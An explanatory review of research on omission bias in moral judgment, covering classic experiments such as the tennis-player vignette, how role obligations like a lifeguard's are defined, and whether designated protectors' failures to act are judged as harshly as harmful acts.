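# Role obligations and omission bias: how people judge protectors who fail to act

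## Omission bias and how it is measured

Omission bias is the tendency to judge a harmful failure to act less harshly than an equally harmful act, or to prefer the failure to act when choosing between the two. Psychologists mostly study it with short stories in which someone either causes a harm by doing something (an act, or commission) or doesn't do something that would have prevented it (an omission). For example, holding a swimmer under the water is an act, while standing at the edge of the pool with a life ring in reach as the swimmer sinks is an omission.

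The person at the edge of the pool could be a bystander, who could help but has no assigned duty to, or the lifeguard, who has a role obligation, meaning a duty that comes with a position. Parents, safety officers and monitors also have role obligations. Experiments can test whether people judge these protectors' failures more harshly than a bystander's, and perhaps as harshly as a harmful act. Those experiments need a baseline for how people judge acts and omissions when nobody in the story has a special duty. Much of that baseline goes back to a story about a tennis player and a salad dressing.

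### The tennis player

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave 57 students at the University of Pennsylvania a story about a tennis tournament. John, the best player at his club, has reached the final against Ivan Lendl, a famous professional. The winner gets $20,000 and the loser $10,000. They are to have dinner at the club the night before the match. Before dinner, John remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the house salad dressing contains it. John thinks that a stomach ache would keep Ivan awake for much of the night and that he himself might then win.

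In one ending, John recommends the house dressing before Ivan has chosen. In another, Ivan asks for the other dressing and John talks him out of it. In a third, Ivan picks the house dressing unprompted and John, who could have warned him, says nothing. Ivan falls ill and John wins in all three endings.

The students rated John's morality in every ending, from 0 (not immoral at all) to -100 (as immoral as possible in that situation). Of the 57, 37 rated his silence less bad than either recommendation, and only one rated an omission worse. In a companion story, an eyewitness named Ellen protected an acquaintance after a car accident by either lying to the police or telling them nothing, and 39 of the 57 rated the silence less bad. Among students who drew the distinction, the ratings differed by an average of 27.6 points, with individual differences ranging from 1 to 70.

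The students also gave written reasons for their judgments. One wrote of the silent ending, "John doesn't plant the seed, he just lets it grow." Another wrote, "It isn't John's responsibility to warn Ivan about the Cayenne." The second student had a point about the story, since John is a rival dining with Ivan and has no assigned duty to look after his health.

### Why the two cases must match

The story is contrived because acts and omissions in ordinary life differ in several ways at once, and most of those differences are good grounds for judging them differently. Someone who fails to give a warning often did not know about the danger. Someone who does harm usually wanted to, while someone who fails to help may have been shy or confused. Acting also takes more effort than doing nothing, and more effort suggests stronger intent. If an experimenter did not control for these differences,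 a milder rating for the omission would not show how people regard omissions as such.

Spranca and colleagues kept John's knowledge, his motive and Ivan's stomach ache the same in every ending. John's effort barely differs, since speaking takes only a sentence. His choice also determines whether Ivan gets ill in every ending. Where John recommends the dressing, Ivan would otherwise have eaten something harmless, and where John stays silent, Ivan would have eaten something harmless if warned.

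The outcome has to match because some people judge by results. In three further endings, the ruse failed and Ivan won anyway. Of the 57 students, 8 rated John's behaviour worse when the ruse worked than when it failed, though he had done the same thing.

Intention is the hardest of these factors to hold constant, because readers infer it for themselves. Spranca and colleagues ran a second version with 36 students, in which John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it unprompted. Thirty-three of the students agreed that John's intention was the same as when he spoke. Ten of those 33 still called the recommendation more immoral, and none called the silence more immoral. The bias persisted, but in a much smaller share of people than before. Intention may not explain the whole drop, because this version also left out what happened to Ivan and asked the question differently.

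Another possible explanation is that people may react more strongly to actions than to omissions, whether the actions are good or bad. To test this, the same researchers described a mechanic, Sam, who can switch a runaway train between two tracks, one with three men at the bottom and one with two. Of 32 students, 21 ranked switching the train towards the three men below letting it roll towards them, and none ranked it above. When the train ended up on the track with two men, ten ranked steering it there above letting it roll there, and nine ranked it below. Some people do react more strongly to both good and bad actions, but this doesn't fully explain the pattern, because extra condemnation of harmful acts was more common than extra credit for helpful ones.

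### Judging others and choosing for oneself

All of these students were judging somebody else. Omission bias can also affect people's own choices, when they prefer to do nothing even though that is more dangerous. The two forms are easy to confuse, and they need different experiments.

Spranca and colleagues tested omission bias in choices by putting 48 people in the position of a physician, a patient or a public health official. An infection has a 20% chance of causing brain damage. A treatment removes that risk but has a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. Most people rated treatment as the better decision, but in 19 of 144 comparisons people rated doing nothing higher. When the researchers swapped the percentages, so that treatment was the riskier option, only 3 of 144 comparisons favoured treatment. One participant explained, "The blame would be yours if brain damage occurred."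 The asymmetry is real but appeared in a minority of responses. The researchers likewise reported that in most of their experiments, most people drew no distinction between acts and omissions.

Vaccination became the standard test case. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, told 53 students about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it but can itself kill. They asked for the highest death rate from the vaccine at which the government should still make it compulsory. Any rate below 10 in 10,000 saves lives on balance, yet 23% of the students would tolerate no deaths from the vaccine, and only 9% went as high as 9 or 10. When the researchers changed the scenario so that the vaccine would kill only children whom the disease would have killed anyway, 47% accepted a risk of 9 in 10,000. The students' comments suggest they were reluctant because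 they saw deaths from the vaccine, but mostly not deaths from the disease, as results of the decision. In a further experiment, the researchers asked people whether they would vaccinate their own child.

In *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994) studied parents' real decisions by mailing a survey to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had run articles for and against the whooping cough vaccine. Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb, the best-known critics of this work, doubted that vaccination is a clean test of omission bias. Parents may hold fixed beliefs about vaccines that have little to do with acting or not acting, and their answers depend on how the question is asked. Connolly and Reb thought it more accurate to ask people whether they would vaccinate than to make them trade off one probability against another.

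Omission bias may appear in how people judge others but not in what they choose to do. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* compared passive with active generosity in a laboratory experiment and found no omission effect in people's choices, but it leaves open whether one exists in their judgments of others. It also describes an experiment by Peter DeScioli and colleagues in which one player divided money with another, and a selfish split went through by default if the player did nothing. Players let the default stand more often when a third person could punish them. That suggests some people choose omissions because they expect others to judge them less harshly, which would make the bias in choice partly a result of the bias in judgment.

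### Wrongness, blame, causal judgment and punishment

Studies of omission bias mainly collect four ratings. Wrongness is how bad the conduct was, blame is how much the person is at fault, causal judgment is how far the person caused the harm, and punishment is what sanction is due. These ratings tend to move together but can differ, so a finding that people judged an omission less harshly is clear only if we know what they rated.

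In his review *Moral Judgments*, Malle (2020) argues for keeping ratings such as wrongness and blame separate because people use different information to make them. On his account, judgments of wrongness mainly concern intentional violations of a moral norm and depend on the person's reasons. For example, a father who hurts his daughter does wrong, unless he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot. Malle treats blame as a separate, more complex judgment, and punishment as close to a moral judgment but not quite one. He is also wary of the word "responsibility", which can mean having caused something, having a duty or deserving blame. That ambiguity is a particular problem in research on how a protector's duty affects blame.

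The size of the difference between acts and omissions can depend heavily on what participants are asked to rate. In *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012) gave 151 students twelve matched pairs of stories about offences from theft to flag-burning, and asked them to rate the wrongness of each offence and choose a prison term. In the pair about a person injured in a fall from a ladder, the act scored 20.0 for wrongness and the omission 11.8, on a scale up to 100 where the researchers had set a bombing with 20 deaths at 70. The average prison terms were 7.3 months for the act and 1.2 months for the omission. The students therefore rated the omission a little over half as wrong as the act, but gave it about a sixth of the punishment. In the littering pair, they rated the omission reliably less wrong, but the difference in punishment was not reliable.

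Students judged the act and the omission to differ in wrongness for all twelve offences when they read the omission first, but for only eight when they read the act first.

People often give their causal judgment as the reason for their other ratings. Of the tennis-story students who rated John's silence less bad and answered the causal questions clearly, 22 out of 26 said that he played a bigger causal role when he recommended the dressing and that this justified their moral ratings. Most of the students who saw no moral difference saw no causal difference either. These answers don't establish which judgment comes first, because someone who already feels that silence is less bad may cite causation to explain the feeling.

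The act-omission gap is the blame people give an act minus the blame they give the matched omission, on the same scale. A circumstance can make the gap smaller but still positive, reduce it to about zero, or reverse it, so that people blame the omission more. A claim that some circumstance "removes omission bias" could loosely describe any of these results. Many experimenters asked about wrongness or punishment but not about blame, so a gap in one of those ratings is only indirect evidence about the gap in blame.

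### How big the effect is

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the tennis and eyewitness stories with 313 American online participants. They preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. The 1991 students had compared all the endings side by side, and critics suspected that this drew attention to the contrast and inflated it. In the new version, each participant read only one ending of each story.

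The effect held up. Jamison and colleagues report it as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. For immorality, d was 0.45 in the tennis story and 0.47 in the eyewitness story. For the compensation that participants would award the victim, it was 0.53 and 0.40. (They call this last measure "responsibility", although an amount of money is closer to a punishment rating.)

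When John's trick worked, participants rated his immorality at 77.7 out of 100 if he had recommended the dressing and 64.3 if he had kept quiet, so they still judged silence to be quite immoral. A d of 0.45 means that, if ratings are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen reader of the recommendation version would judge John more harshly than a randomly chosen reader of the silence version about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

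Jamison and colleagues calculated that the original effects had a d of 1.2 or more, though those figures come from people comparing endings side by side and don't convert neatly. When each reader saw only one ending, participants also thought that the person who acted had intended the harm more (d = 0.28 in the tennis story and 0.58 in the eyewitness story), so some of the gap in judgments may reflect the ordinary and sensible view that worse intentions deserve harsher judgment. Their causal question is also weaker evidence than it seems, because they asked whether John "understood that his behavior would affect Ivan", which is closer to a question about knowledge than about causation.

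In a preregistered meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) pooled 49 effects from 21 samples in 13 articles and estimated an overall effect of g = 0.45, where g is a close relative of d. The match with the replication is reassuring, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14, a barely noticeable effect, to 0.77, a large one. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. Tests for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive findings and leave out null ones, gave mixed results with some signs of bias, and the effect remained after most of the corrections.

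An earlier poster of the same project, *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality* by Yeung, Yay and Feldman, reported an average of 0.80. It attributed about 94% of the variation between results to real differences between studies rather than chance, and some studies found almost no effect or the opposite one. With that much variation, you can't predict a particular case from the average. The published analysis found some indication that role responsibility matters, but had too few studies to be sure.

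Researchers also disagree about whether "bias" is the right word. Spranca and colleagues used it because they held, along with philosophers such as Jonathan Bennett and Peter Singer, that an act and an omission matched in this way are morally equivalent, so anyone who rates them differently is mistaken. They allowed that people might make better judgments overall by keeping to the distinction between acts and omissions, but thought this unlikely. Other philosophers, including Frances Kamm, defend the distinction itself. If they are right, some of the 37 students who judged John's silence less harshly were not making a mistake. DeScioli and colleagues avoid the issue by using the term "omission effect".

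## What makes someone a designated protector

John had no more duty to protect Ivan than any other dinner guest did. A designated protector has such a duty because others have openly assigned them the job of preventing a particular kind of harm to particular people. A lifeguard on shift is the standard example. Other cases are less clear. Parents have a protective duty although nobody appointed them. A champion swimmer sunbathing by the water may seem like the natural rescuer without having been given the job. Experimenters need to be able to tell protectors from bystanders in order to compare them.

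### Duties to everyone and duties to someone

Philosophers separate natural duties, which everyone owes to everyone, from special obligations, which a person owes only to some people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* gives the example of sitting in a bar and knowing that someone has poisoned the drink of the woman next to you. You have a natural duty to warn her, even if you are the only person who can, because anyone else who sat there and knew about the poison would have the same duty. Now suppose you have promised a friend to remind him, whenever he starts to drink, that he gave up alcohol for Lent. The other customers may also know that he gave it up, but only you would break a promise by saying nothing when he orders a beer.

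Role obligations are also special obligations. Michael Hardimon's *Role Obligations* (1994) defines a role obligation as a moral requirement attached to an institutional role, such as citizen, sister or bus driver. On this definition, the role's function determines what the requirement is, and the role itself makes it binding. A lifeguard's function is to stop people drowning, so the lifeguard has to watch the water and go in when someone is in trouble. Simmons's *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (2000) quotes Hardimon's definition before arguing against his view.

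A protector's duty to watch for danger matters as much as the duty to respond to it. In *Do no harm*, Baron (1996) says he expects his own doctor to look at his blood test results before filing them, but he wouldn't expect another doctor who happened to see them lying on a table to tell him about a problem. A bystander has to help once she notices an emergency, but a protector also has to notice it. A lifeguard who misses a drowning because she is reading a magazine has already failed in her duty, even though a sunbather who missed it the same way would have done nothing wrong.

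### Ability and rank

Ballivian (2019), in *The Capacity to Aid*, discusses the "capacity principle", the idea that whoever is best able to help has the duty to help. He finds it intuitive that the strongest swimmer on the beach has the greatest responsibility to save a drowning child. He also quotes an objection from the political theorist David Miller, that the principle confuses how effective a rescuer would be with how much of a burden the rescue would be for that person. The strongest swimmer may also be the most frightened. Ballivian replies that the burden is irrelevant. If one person on the beach is in work clothes and another is in a swimsuit, and they could save the child equally well, he thinks their obligations are equally strong even though one of them will ruin their clothes.

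Neither version makes the swimmer a protector. If a much better swimmer sits down next to her, the capacity principle shifts most of the burden to the newcomer. A lifeguard's duty doesn't shift in this way, so a lifeguard must still act even if an Olympic swimmer is sitting nearby.

Miller, in *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, describes a lifeguard at lunch who is told that a bather is thrashing about and replies that he will see to it after he has finished his beer and sandwich. The person who alerted him swims out and saves the bather. On Miller's account, this rescuer acted on a humanitarian duty, which others generally have no right to enforce. The lifeguard failed in a duty of justice, so the rescuer had the right to force him into the water and can now claim any costs from him.

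Miller argues that a lone passer-by who can save someone without much sacrifice also has a duty of justice to do it, partly because the victim depends on that one person. So a lifeguard's duty to attempt a rescue need not be stricter than a lone passer-by's. The lifeguard's appointment settles whose duty it is when several people could act.

Rank is also easy to confuse with a protective duty because the two often come together. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018), in *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility*, define a social role as existing within an institution, such as a company, a family or a sports team. They say it consists of activities that the holder may or must perform, the holder's authority relations with other roles in the institution, and moral expectations about how the holder should carry out those activities.

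Of the three parts of Willemsen and colleagues' definition, which they call rough, only authority relations concern rank. A protective duty belongs with the other two, required activities and moral expectations. A pool's finance director may rank far above its lifeguards without having any duty to watch the swimmers. The researchers' experiment, which compared blame for a manager and a technician, couldn't show which of the three parts produced the result. Findings about bosses are therefore weak evidence about protectors, unless the boss also had the job of preventing the harm.

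### Where protective duties come from

A protective duty can arise from a contract or appointment, a promise, taking charge of someone, having created the danger, or a family tie.

Contracts and appointments are the least controversial source of a protector's duty, since the person has agreed to take on a burden for somebody else. Much of what they agree to goes unstated. Baron treats a doctor's duty to a patient as a promise contained in the definition of the role. Likewise, a lifeguard has agreed to interrupt a meal to rescue a swimmer, even if the contract doesn't mention it.

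A promise can also create a protector's duty without any institution. A neighbour who offers to watch your children in the paddling pool while you answer the phone takes on much of a lifeguard's duty until you return. Some commitments have no clear starting point. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, call commitments to friends tacit, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a commitment can build up through a series of events, none of which would matter by itself.

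People can also commit themselves by taking charge of someone. Suppose a man in a crowded station takes a lost toddler by the hand to look for her parents. He can't then change his mind and walk off, because other people who would have helped saw that she was with someone and moved on. He may have had only a general duty to help at the start, but now the child depends on him in particular. His duty to her plausibly lasts until he hands her to a parent or station staff.

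Someone who creates a danger has a duty that other people nearby don't share. Collins (2016), in *Distributing States' Duties*, lists several connections that can single out who owes a duty to another person, including a purely causal contribution to that person's situation. A hiker who dislodges a rock that injures someone below should be the first to climb down, even if she was being careful. But some causal links are too weak to create a duty. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a landlord who rents a flat to a couple gives them the privacy to start a family, which helps cause their child's existence, but the landlord has no parental obligations.

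Philosophers disagree about whether parents' duties come from causing a child to exist or from accepting the role of parent. According to the encyclopedia, David Archard argues that people who cause a child to exist must make sure that somebody looks after it properly, either by doing so themselves or by finding adoptive parents. Voluntarists, who think people take on special obligations only by choice, reply that parental duties begin when someone accepts them. If having sex counts as accepting them, the two views lead to almost the same conclusions.

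Duties to siblings and ageing parents are harder to explain, since nobody chooses these relatives. Hardimon attacked the simple voluntarist view, which he called the "standard view", that institutional duties have no moral force if others impose them on us or we are born into them. He thought an unchosen role can bind if it is "reflectively acceptable", meaning that someone who stepped back from it would judge that people ought to occupy it. Simmons replies that the standard view is true if stated differently.

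The encyclopedia tests this kind of idea with the West Side Reading Group. Your neighbours set up a monthly book group, declare everyone in a certain part of town a member, and require members to attend. The group is good, but it seems absurd that you would violate an obligation by staying home. So the merits of a role can't be enough to bind the people in it. The example counts heavily against duties that someone creates by putting your name on a list, but much less against family duties, which usually rest on years of shared life.

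### The marks of a full designation

These writers' arguments and examples suggest that a full designation has five features: a named holder, the holder's acceptance, a defined harm and defined people to protect, power to act, and public knowledge of the assignment. None of the writers presents these as a checklist.

When nobody has been appointed as protector, several people can each have a reason to act while nobody in particular has the duty. Miller argues that when several people could carry out a rescue, the duty belongs first to the group, which must share it out fairly. They might draw straws, or two might row while a third pushes the boat out, without discussing it. Appointing a protector assigns the duty in advance. Miller thinks that where people are likely to need rescuing, the duty should go to paid professionals.

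The psychologists Lagnado and Gerstenberg note in *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility* that a person usually has to understand and agree to a role, and be capable of carrying it out, before others can hold them responsible for its tasks. People can accept a role half-heartedly. According to *Identification, Meaning, and the Normativity of Social Roles* (2011), people who identify with a role have a weighty reason to perform its duties, because doing so gives them meaning and self-determination. A lifeguard who took the job to get a tan may lack that reason, but he still agreed to do it and the swimmers rely on him.

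A protector's power to act includes skill, equipment and permission. Public knowledge that someone is the protector affects what everyone else does. Parents let their children go deeper when they can see a lifeguard, and strong swimmers on the beach may leave rescues to the lifeguard.

A protector also needs to know whom to protect and from what. The California State Parks manual requires lifeguards to be dedicated to the safety of "those they are assigned to protect". Employers can read such a limit strictly. According to a case study by NHSEB, an American ethics competition for schools, the lifeguard Tomas Lopez rescued a drowning man outside his zone after getting a colleague to take over his post, and his company fired him almost immediately. His contract covered only a certain area, and signs outside it warned people to swim at their own risk. FindLaw reported that the company offered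 him his job back after a national outcry, and he turned it down.

Lopez had not agreed to protect the drowning man, but he still had the same duty to help as any capable swimmer. Whether his role could cancel that duty depends on how roles work. Russell (2025), in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, describes three models. On the balancing model, a role adds reasons, which its holder weighs against all the others. On the shielding model, a role has its own moral code, which excludes all outside reasons. Russell prefers the filtering model, on which a role limits which considerations its holder may or must act on. The company's rule makes moral sense only if the role shields Lopez from the needs of swimmers beyond the signs or filters those needs out. On the balancing model, he had very little to weigh against the man's life once his post was covered.

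A designation can have all the marks and still create no moral duty. A gang of burglars can choose a lookout who agrees to warn them about the police, has a whistle and is known to the whole gang, but he does nothing wrong by keeping quiet when the police arrive. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the far worse example of a concentration camp commandant whose position required him to commit murder. Hardimon meant his test of reflective acceptability to solve this problem, and protective jobs such as lifeguarding pass it easily.

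### Hard cases

A lifeguard who spends her day off on the beach where she works has the skill to protect swimmers, but nobody has assigned her to do so that day, and she agreed to watch the water only during her shifts. If she sees someone drowning, she has to go in, and people may expect more of her than of other sunbathers because her training makes the rescue safer. But if she is asleep when it happens, she has done nothing wrong. This intuition changes if she is still wearing her uniform, because swimmers may go further out thinking she is watching. She ought to cover it up or tell them she is off duty.

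A strong swimmer on the beach has the power to act but none of the other marks of a designated protector. If she is the only person who can swim, Miller thinks others may use reasonable force to make her act, such as threatening to throw her expensive camera into the sea. If there are several good swimmers, the duty belongs to the group until they assign it. Once they have fairly picked her, she is close to fully designated, because there is one named rescuer, one victim and a crowd who all know about it. People should therefore see the biggest difference between a lifeguard and a strong swimmer when other good swimmers are around.

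A babysitter agreed to stay until ten, and at half past ten the parents still aren't home. Her agreement has run out, but almost everyone would think it terrible if she left a small child alone in the house. Miller argues that a duty of rescue, once it has arisen, lasts until the rescuer has discharged it or circumstances have changed, for example because a more competent rescuer has arrived. He is writing about chance encounters, but the argument seems even stronger for someone who has taken charge of a child. The babysitter can be angry and ask for more money, but she can't leave. Her duty ends when she hands the child over, even if she is still in the house.

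A building site has a named safety officer who accepted the job, and everyone knows who she is and which dangers she looks out for. One morning she sees that a scaffold is about to give way, but only the site manager can halt the work. Willemsen and colleagues observe that the right to intervene typically belongs to a manager's role and not to a technician's. Her duty is limited to what she can do, so she is at fault if she fails to warn the workers and the manager, but much less so if she warns them and the manager ignores her. Some of the blame also belongs to the company that gave her the title without the authority, especially if the workers took fewer precautions because they trusted her.

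If the scaffold is seconds from collapse, she should probably stop the work anyway. Baron, a utilitarian, thinks people should generally respect lines of authority because crossing them weakens a useful system. He weighs that damage against other harms, and here it is small compared with the loss of several lives.

While an employee is on holiday, her manager adds her to the list on the wall as the fire monitor for her floor, without asking her. There is a fire on the day she returns, and she leaves the building without checking the meeting rooms. If she hasn't seen the list, she has only the duties of any other employee, and her manager is at fault for the unchecked rooms. The case is harder if she returned weeks before the fire, saw the list and said nothing, because her colleagues have relied on her.

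Her silence might count as tacit consent if it meets the conditions Simmons set in 1979, which are listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia. She must know that the situation calls for her consent, know how and by when to refuse, and be able to refuse without extreme hardship. A new employee who fears for her job may not meet the last condition. Fairness also matters. Miller holds that someone whom a group picks out of prejudice has no duty of justice to carry out the rescue, though he may still have a strong reason to do it. An employee who is always given the unwanted jobs has a good complaint against her manager, but that doesn't excuse her from knocking on a door she is walking past.

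## Experiments on roles and the gap between harmful acts and omissions

Most people would blame a lifeguard more than a sunbather for watching a child drown, and probably also for drowning a child. A role changes omission bias only if it raises blame for the omission and blame for the act by different amounts. Testing this requires blame ratings for a stranger's act, a stranger's omission, a protector's act and a protector's omission. Few studies collect all four, and the best known of these dates from 1996.

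### Smaller, absent and reversed gaps

As an invented example of the four ratings, suppose readers rate blame from 0 to 100 and give a stranger 80 for pushing a child who can't swim into a pool, and 40 for watching the child fall in and doing nothing. The act-omission gap for strangers is then 40 points. The table adds three possible results for a lifeguard.

| Who is judged | Blame for the act | Blame for the omission | Gap |
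|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Lifeguard, smaller gap | 92 | 85 | 7 |
| Lifeguard, absent gap | 92 | 92 | 0 |
| Lifeguard, reversed gap | 85 | 92 | −7 |

In the smaller-gap row, the role adds 12 points to blame for the act and 45 points to blame for the omission, so the gap falls from 40 to 7. These readers still blame the lifeguard more for pushing the child than for watching, so the role has not removed omission bias.

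In the same row, the lifeguard gets 85 for doing nothing, which is more than the stranger gets for pushing the child in. This shows how harshly people judge protectors, but it doesn't show that the gap between harmful acts and omissions is reversed, because it compares two different people. The gap is reversed only if readers blame the lifeguard more for watching than for pushing.

Averages also don't show how many people see a difference. A gap of 7 could mean that every reader rates the omission slightly lower than the act, or that one reader in ten rates it 70 points lower while the other nine rate the two the same. Some students did rate the two versions of the tennis story that far apart. An experimenter can count the people who draw the distinction only by giving each reader both versions.

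### The ceiling problem

Blame ratings for protectors tend to fall near the top of the scale, which can hide the gap between acts and omissions. Suppose that being a lifeguard adds 60 points to a reader's blame, whether the lifeguard pushes the child or only watches. If the reader would then want to give 140 for pushing and 100 for watching, but the scale stops at 100, she enters 100 for both. The two ratings are equal, although she still thinks that pushing the child is far worse.

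Psychologists call this a ceiling effect. It is a particular problem here because it can look like the result researchers are looking for, a smaller gap between the ratings of acts and omissions. The stranger's act is already rated 80, so its rating can rise by only 20 points, while the rating of the stranger's omission can rise by 60. Anything that makes readers harsher overall will therefore tend to narrow the gap. In the invented example, an average of 92 for the lifeguard's act would mean that many readers had answered 100 or close to it, and some of the gap's fall from 40 to 7 could come from the scale's upper limit.

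A ceiling on the rating scale could explain why the gap between harmful acts and omissions shrinks or disappears, but not why it reverses. A participant who thinks the act is worse may give both the maximum rating, but the ceiling won't make them rate the omission as worse.

To avoid this problem, experimenters can choose a milder harm, such as a sprained ankle instead of a drowning, though if the harm is too trivial, all the ratings cluster at the bottom. They can also leave room at the top of the scale by placing an extreme crime well below the maximum, as DeScioli and colleagues did with their bombing. Or they can ask readers directly which of two lifeguards behaved worse. The reader who entered 100 twice would then pick the one who pushed the child. But asking directly draws attention to the contrast, which may encourage people to see a difference they would otherwise have ignored.

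### Why a non-significant gap may still be there

Researchers usually call a difference "statistically significant" if a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time when there was no real difference. A non-significant result means only that the data are consistent with no difference, and they may also be consistent with a fairly large one.

Suppose 50 people read each version of the lifeguard case and their answers have a standard deviation, the typical spread around the average, of 25 points. The 95% confidence interval for the lifeguard's 7-point gap then runs from about −3 to 17. The gap isn't significant, but it could plausibly be as large as 17 points, close to half the stranger's gap. With 1,000 readers per version and the same averages, the interval would run from about 5 to 9, and the gap would be clearly above zero, even though the lifeguard's role would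 have had the same effect in both experiments.

To show that there is no gap, researchers have to decide before collecting data how small a gap would count as none, such as anything under 5 points in either direction. They then need enough data for the whole confidence interval to fall within those limits. With answers this varied, that would take several hundred readers per version.

A related mistake is to conclude that the role made a difference because the gap is significant for strangers but not for protectors. One gap may be just above the significance threshold and the other just below it. Researchers have to test the difference between the two gaps directly, which statisticians call testing for an interaction. In the invented example with 50 readers per version, the gaps differ by 33 points, with an interval from about 19 to 47. That is good evidence that the lifeguard's role shrank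 the gap, but it doesn't show whether any gap remains.

Testing whether a role changes the gap between harmful acts and omissions takes many more people than testing for the gap itself, because the researcher is subtracting one uncertain estimate of the gap from another. When Jamison and colleagues repeated the tennis story, they found a gap of d = 0.45. An experiment in which each person reads one story needs about 155 readers to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. It would need about 620 to have the same chance of detecting that a role had removed the gap, and about 2,500 to detect that the role had halved it.

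### Haidt and Baron's experiments

Psychologists usually trace the idea that roles affect omission bias to *Social Roles and the Moral Judgment of Acts and Omissions* (Haidt and Baron, 1996). Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron ran three experiments using short stories about one person harming another. They varied two features of the relationship: solidarity, or how close the two people were (friends or strangers, for example), and hierarchy, or whether the person doing the harm was the victim's superior or equal. They took both terms from work that V. Lee Hamilton and Joseph Sanders published in 1981.

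Participants judged each person's morality both for a harmful act and for an equivalent omission, such as lying and intentionally withholding the truth.

Participants judged the act to be worse than the omission. This gap was larger when the person had a low-responsibility role, such as stranger or equal, than when the role carried more responsibility, such as friend or boss. This difference alone doesn't show whether the gap for friends and bosses was small or absent.

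Haidt states the finding more strongly in *Research and Publications by Jonathan Haidt*, an annotated list on his website. He reports that in the same experiments the difference "goes away" when the person is, for example, a friend or boss whose role requires looking out for the victim. The same sentence appears in his *Moral Psychology*, a page last updated in 2010. This one-line description gives no figures, so "goes away" might mean that the gap was close to zero or only that it was no longer statistically significant. The more cautious claim in the published abstract, that responsibility shrinks the gap, is the one to rely on.

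The direction in which the ratings moved gives that conclusion some support. According to Willemsen and colleagues, Haidt and Baron found that people who read about a superior doing something harmful blamed him much more than other readers blamed an ordinary employee in the same story. Since rank also raised condemnation of the act, the gap could shrink only if condemnation of the omission rose by more. But the same pattern could appear if ratings of the superior's act were already so close to the top of the scale that they had little room to rise.

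The finding is also limited because Haidt and Baron asked how moral the conduct was, which is closer to a rating of wrongness than of blame or punishment. In a study by DeScioli and colleagues, students distinguished between acts and omissions much more when choosing prison terms than when rating wrongness. People could therefore see a friend's silence as almost as wrong as a friend's lie but still want to punish the lie much more.

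Asking the same people about both the act and the omission tends to enlarge the gap between their ratings, and the order of the questions matters, as DeScioli and colleagues found. Someone who has just condemned a friend's lie may notice that the friend's silence would do the same damage, and rate it nearly the same to be consistent. She may be less inclined to match the ratings for a stranger, whose silence is easier to excuse. It is an open question whether roles would still have an effect if each person read only one version.

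### What the 1996 roles tell us about protectors

Haidt and Baron thought that responses to the high-responsibility roles "seem to reflect" a consequentialist perspective, meaning participants focused on the outcome rather than whether the person had broken a prohibition. If someone sells a friend a car with failing brakes, the friend ends up with a dangerous car whether the seller lies about the brakes or keeps quiet. A person who looks only at the result will judge the lie and the silence alike, but a person who cares about the rule against lying will judge the lie more harshly.

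This explains the results, but it isn't the only explanation. A person could reject consequentialism completely and still condemn a friend's silence about the brakes because it breaks a duty to mention them, whatever happens to the car. Full consequentialists would see no difference between a stranger's lie and a stranger's silence either, so participants who drew that distinction were not consequentialists in general.

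An experimenter could separate the two explanations by changing the outcome, so that the friend's brakes fail in some versions and a mechanic spots the problem before anyone drives the car in others. If people focus on outcomes, they should be much more lenient when the mechanic steps in. If they focus on the friend's duty, they should condemn the silence almost as much either way. Spranca and colleagues similarly compared tennis stories in which John's trick worked and failed, but John had no special duty to Ivan.

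Friends and bosses are also unusual protectors. A friend owes you loyalty and honesty, but nobody has given them the job of preventing a particular harm to you. A boss may have some duty to look after staff, but also has authority, and readers may be reacting to that. A lifeguard is a clearer case, because a specific person is responsible for protecting defined people from a defined danger. It seems reasonable to expect a lifeguard's role to have a bigger effect, because the duty is so specific and swimmers rely on it, but this extrapolates from friends and bosses, and the 1996 experiments did not test it.

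In Haidt and Baron's 1996 pair about honesty, the friend kept silent on purpose, but many real protectors fail because they are tired, distracted or reading a magazine. A lifeguard who sees the child and decides to do nothing resembles the silent friend. A lifeguard who never looked up has not chosen to let the child drown, so the matching act would be an accident, such as knocking the child into the water with a carelessly swung rescue pole. A role might affect one of these comparisons much more than the other.

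### Rank without omissions

Several studies on rank cover only people who acted, so they can show that position affects blame but not how it affects the act-omission gap.

Willemsen and colleagues gave 209 online participants a story about a company that needs to save money. A technician tells the manager about a cheap new spare part that increases emissions. Both say they don't care about harming the environment. The manager decides to install the part, which harms the environment. In another version, the manager steps back and the technician makes the decision. Participants rated how much blame each man deserved on a scale from 1 to 7.

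Participants blamed the manager more than the technician in both versions. The manager's blame hardly depended on who had decided, while the technician's rose slightly when the decision was his. Participants also saw the manager as the bigger cause of the harm when he decided, but when the technician decided, the causation ratings for the two did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that the manager's role raises his blame beyond his part in causing the harm.

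This is the closest the experiment comes to an omission. A manager who hands over the decision does less than one who makes it, yet participants blamed him about as much. But he still takes part in a plan he knows will cause harm, which makes him more like an accomplice than someone who failed to stop it. Each participant also rated both men, so the contrast between them was hard to miss.

The effect reversed when the spare part lowered emissions, and participants praised the technician more than the manager. Earlier experiments by Kai Kaspar and colleagues found the same asymmetry between a boss and an employee in Germany and the United Arab Emirates. A role therefore doesn't simply amplify moral judgments. People seem to expect a manager to avoid harm but give him little credit when things turn out well.

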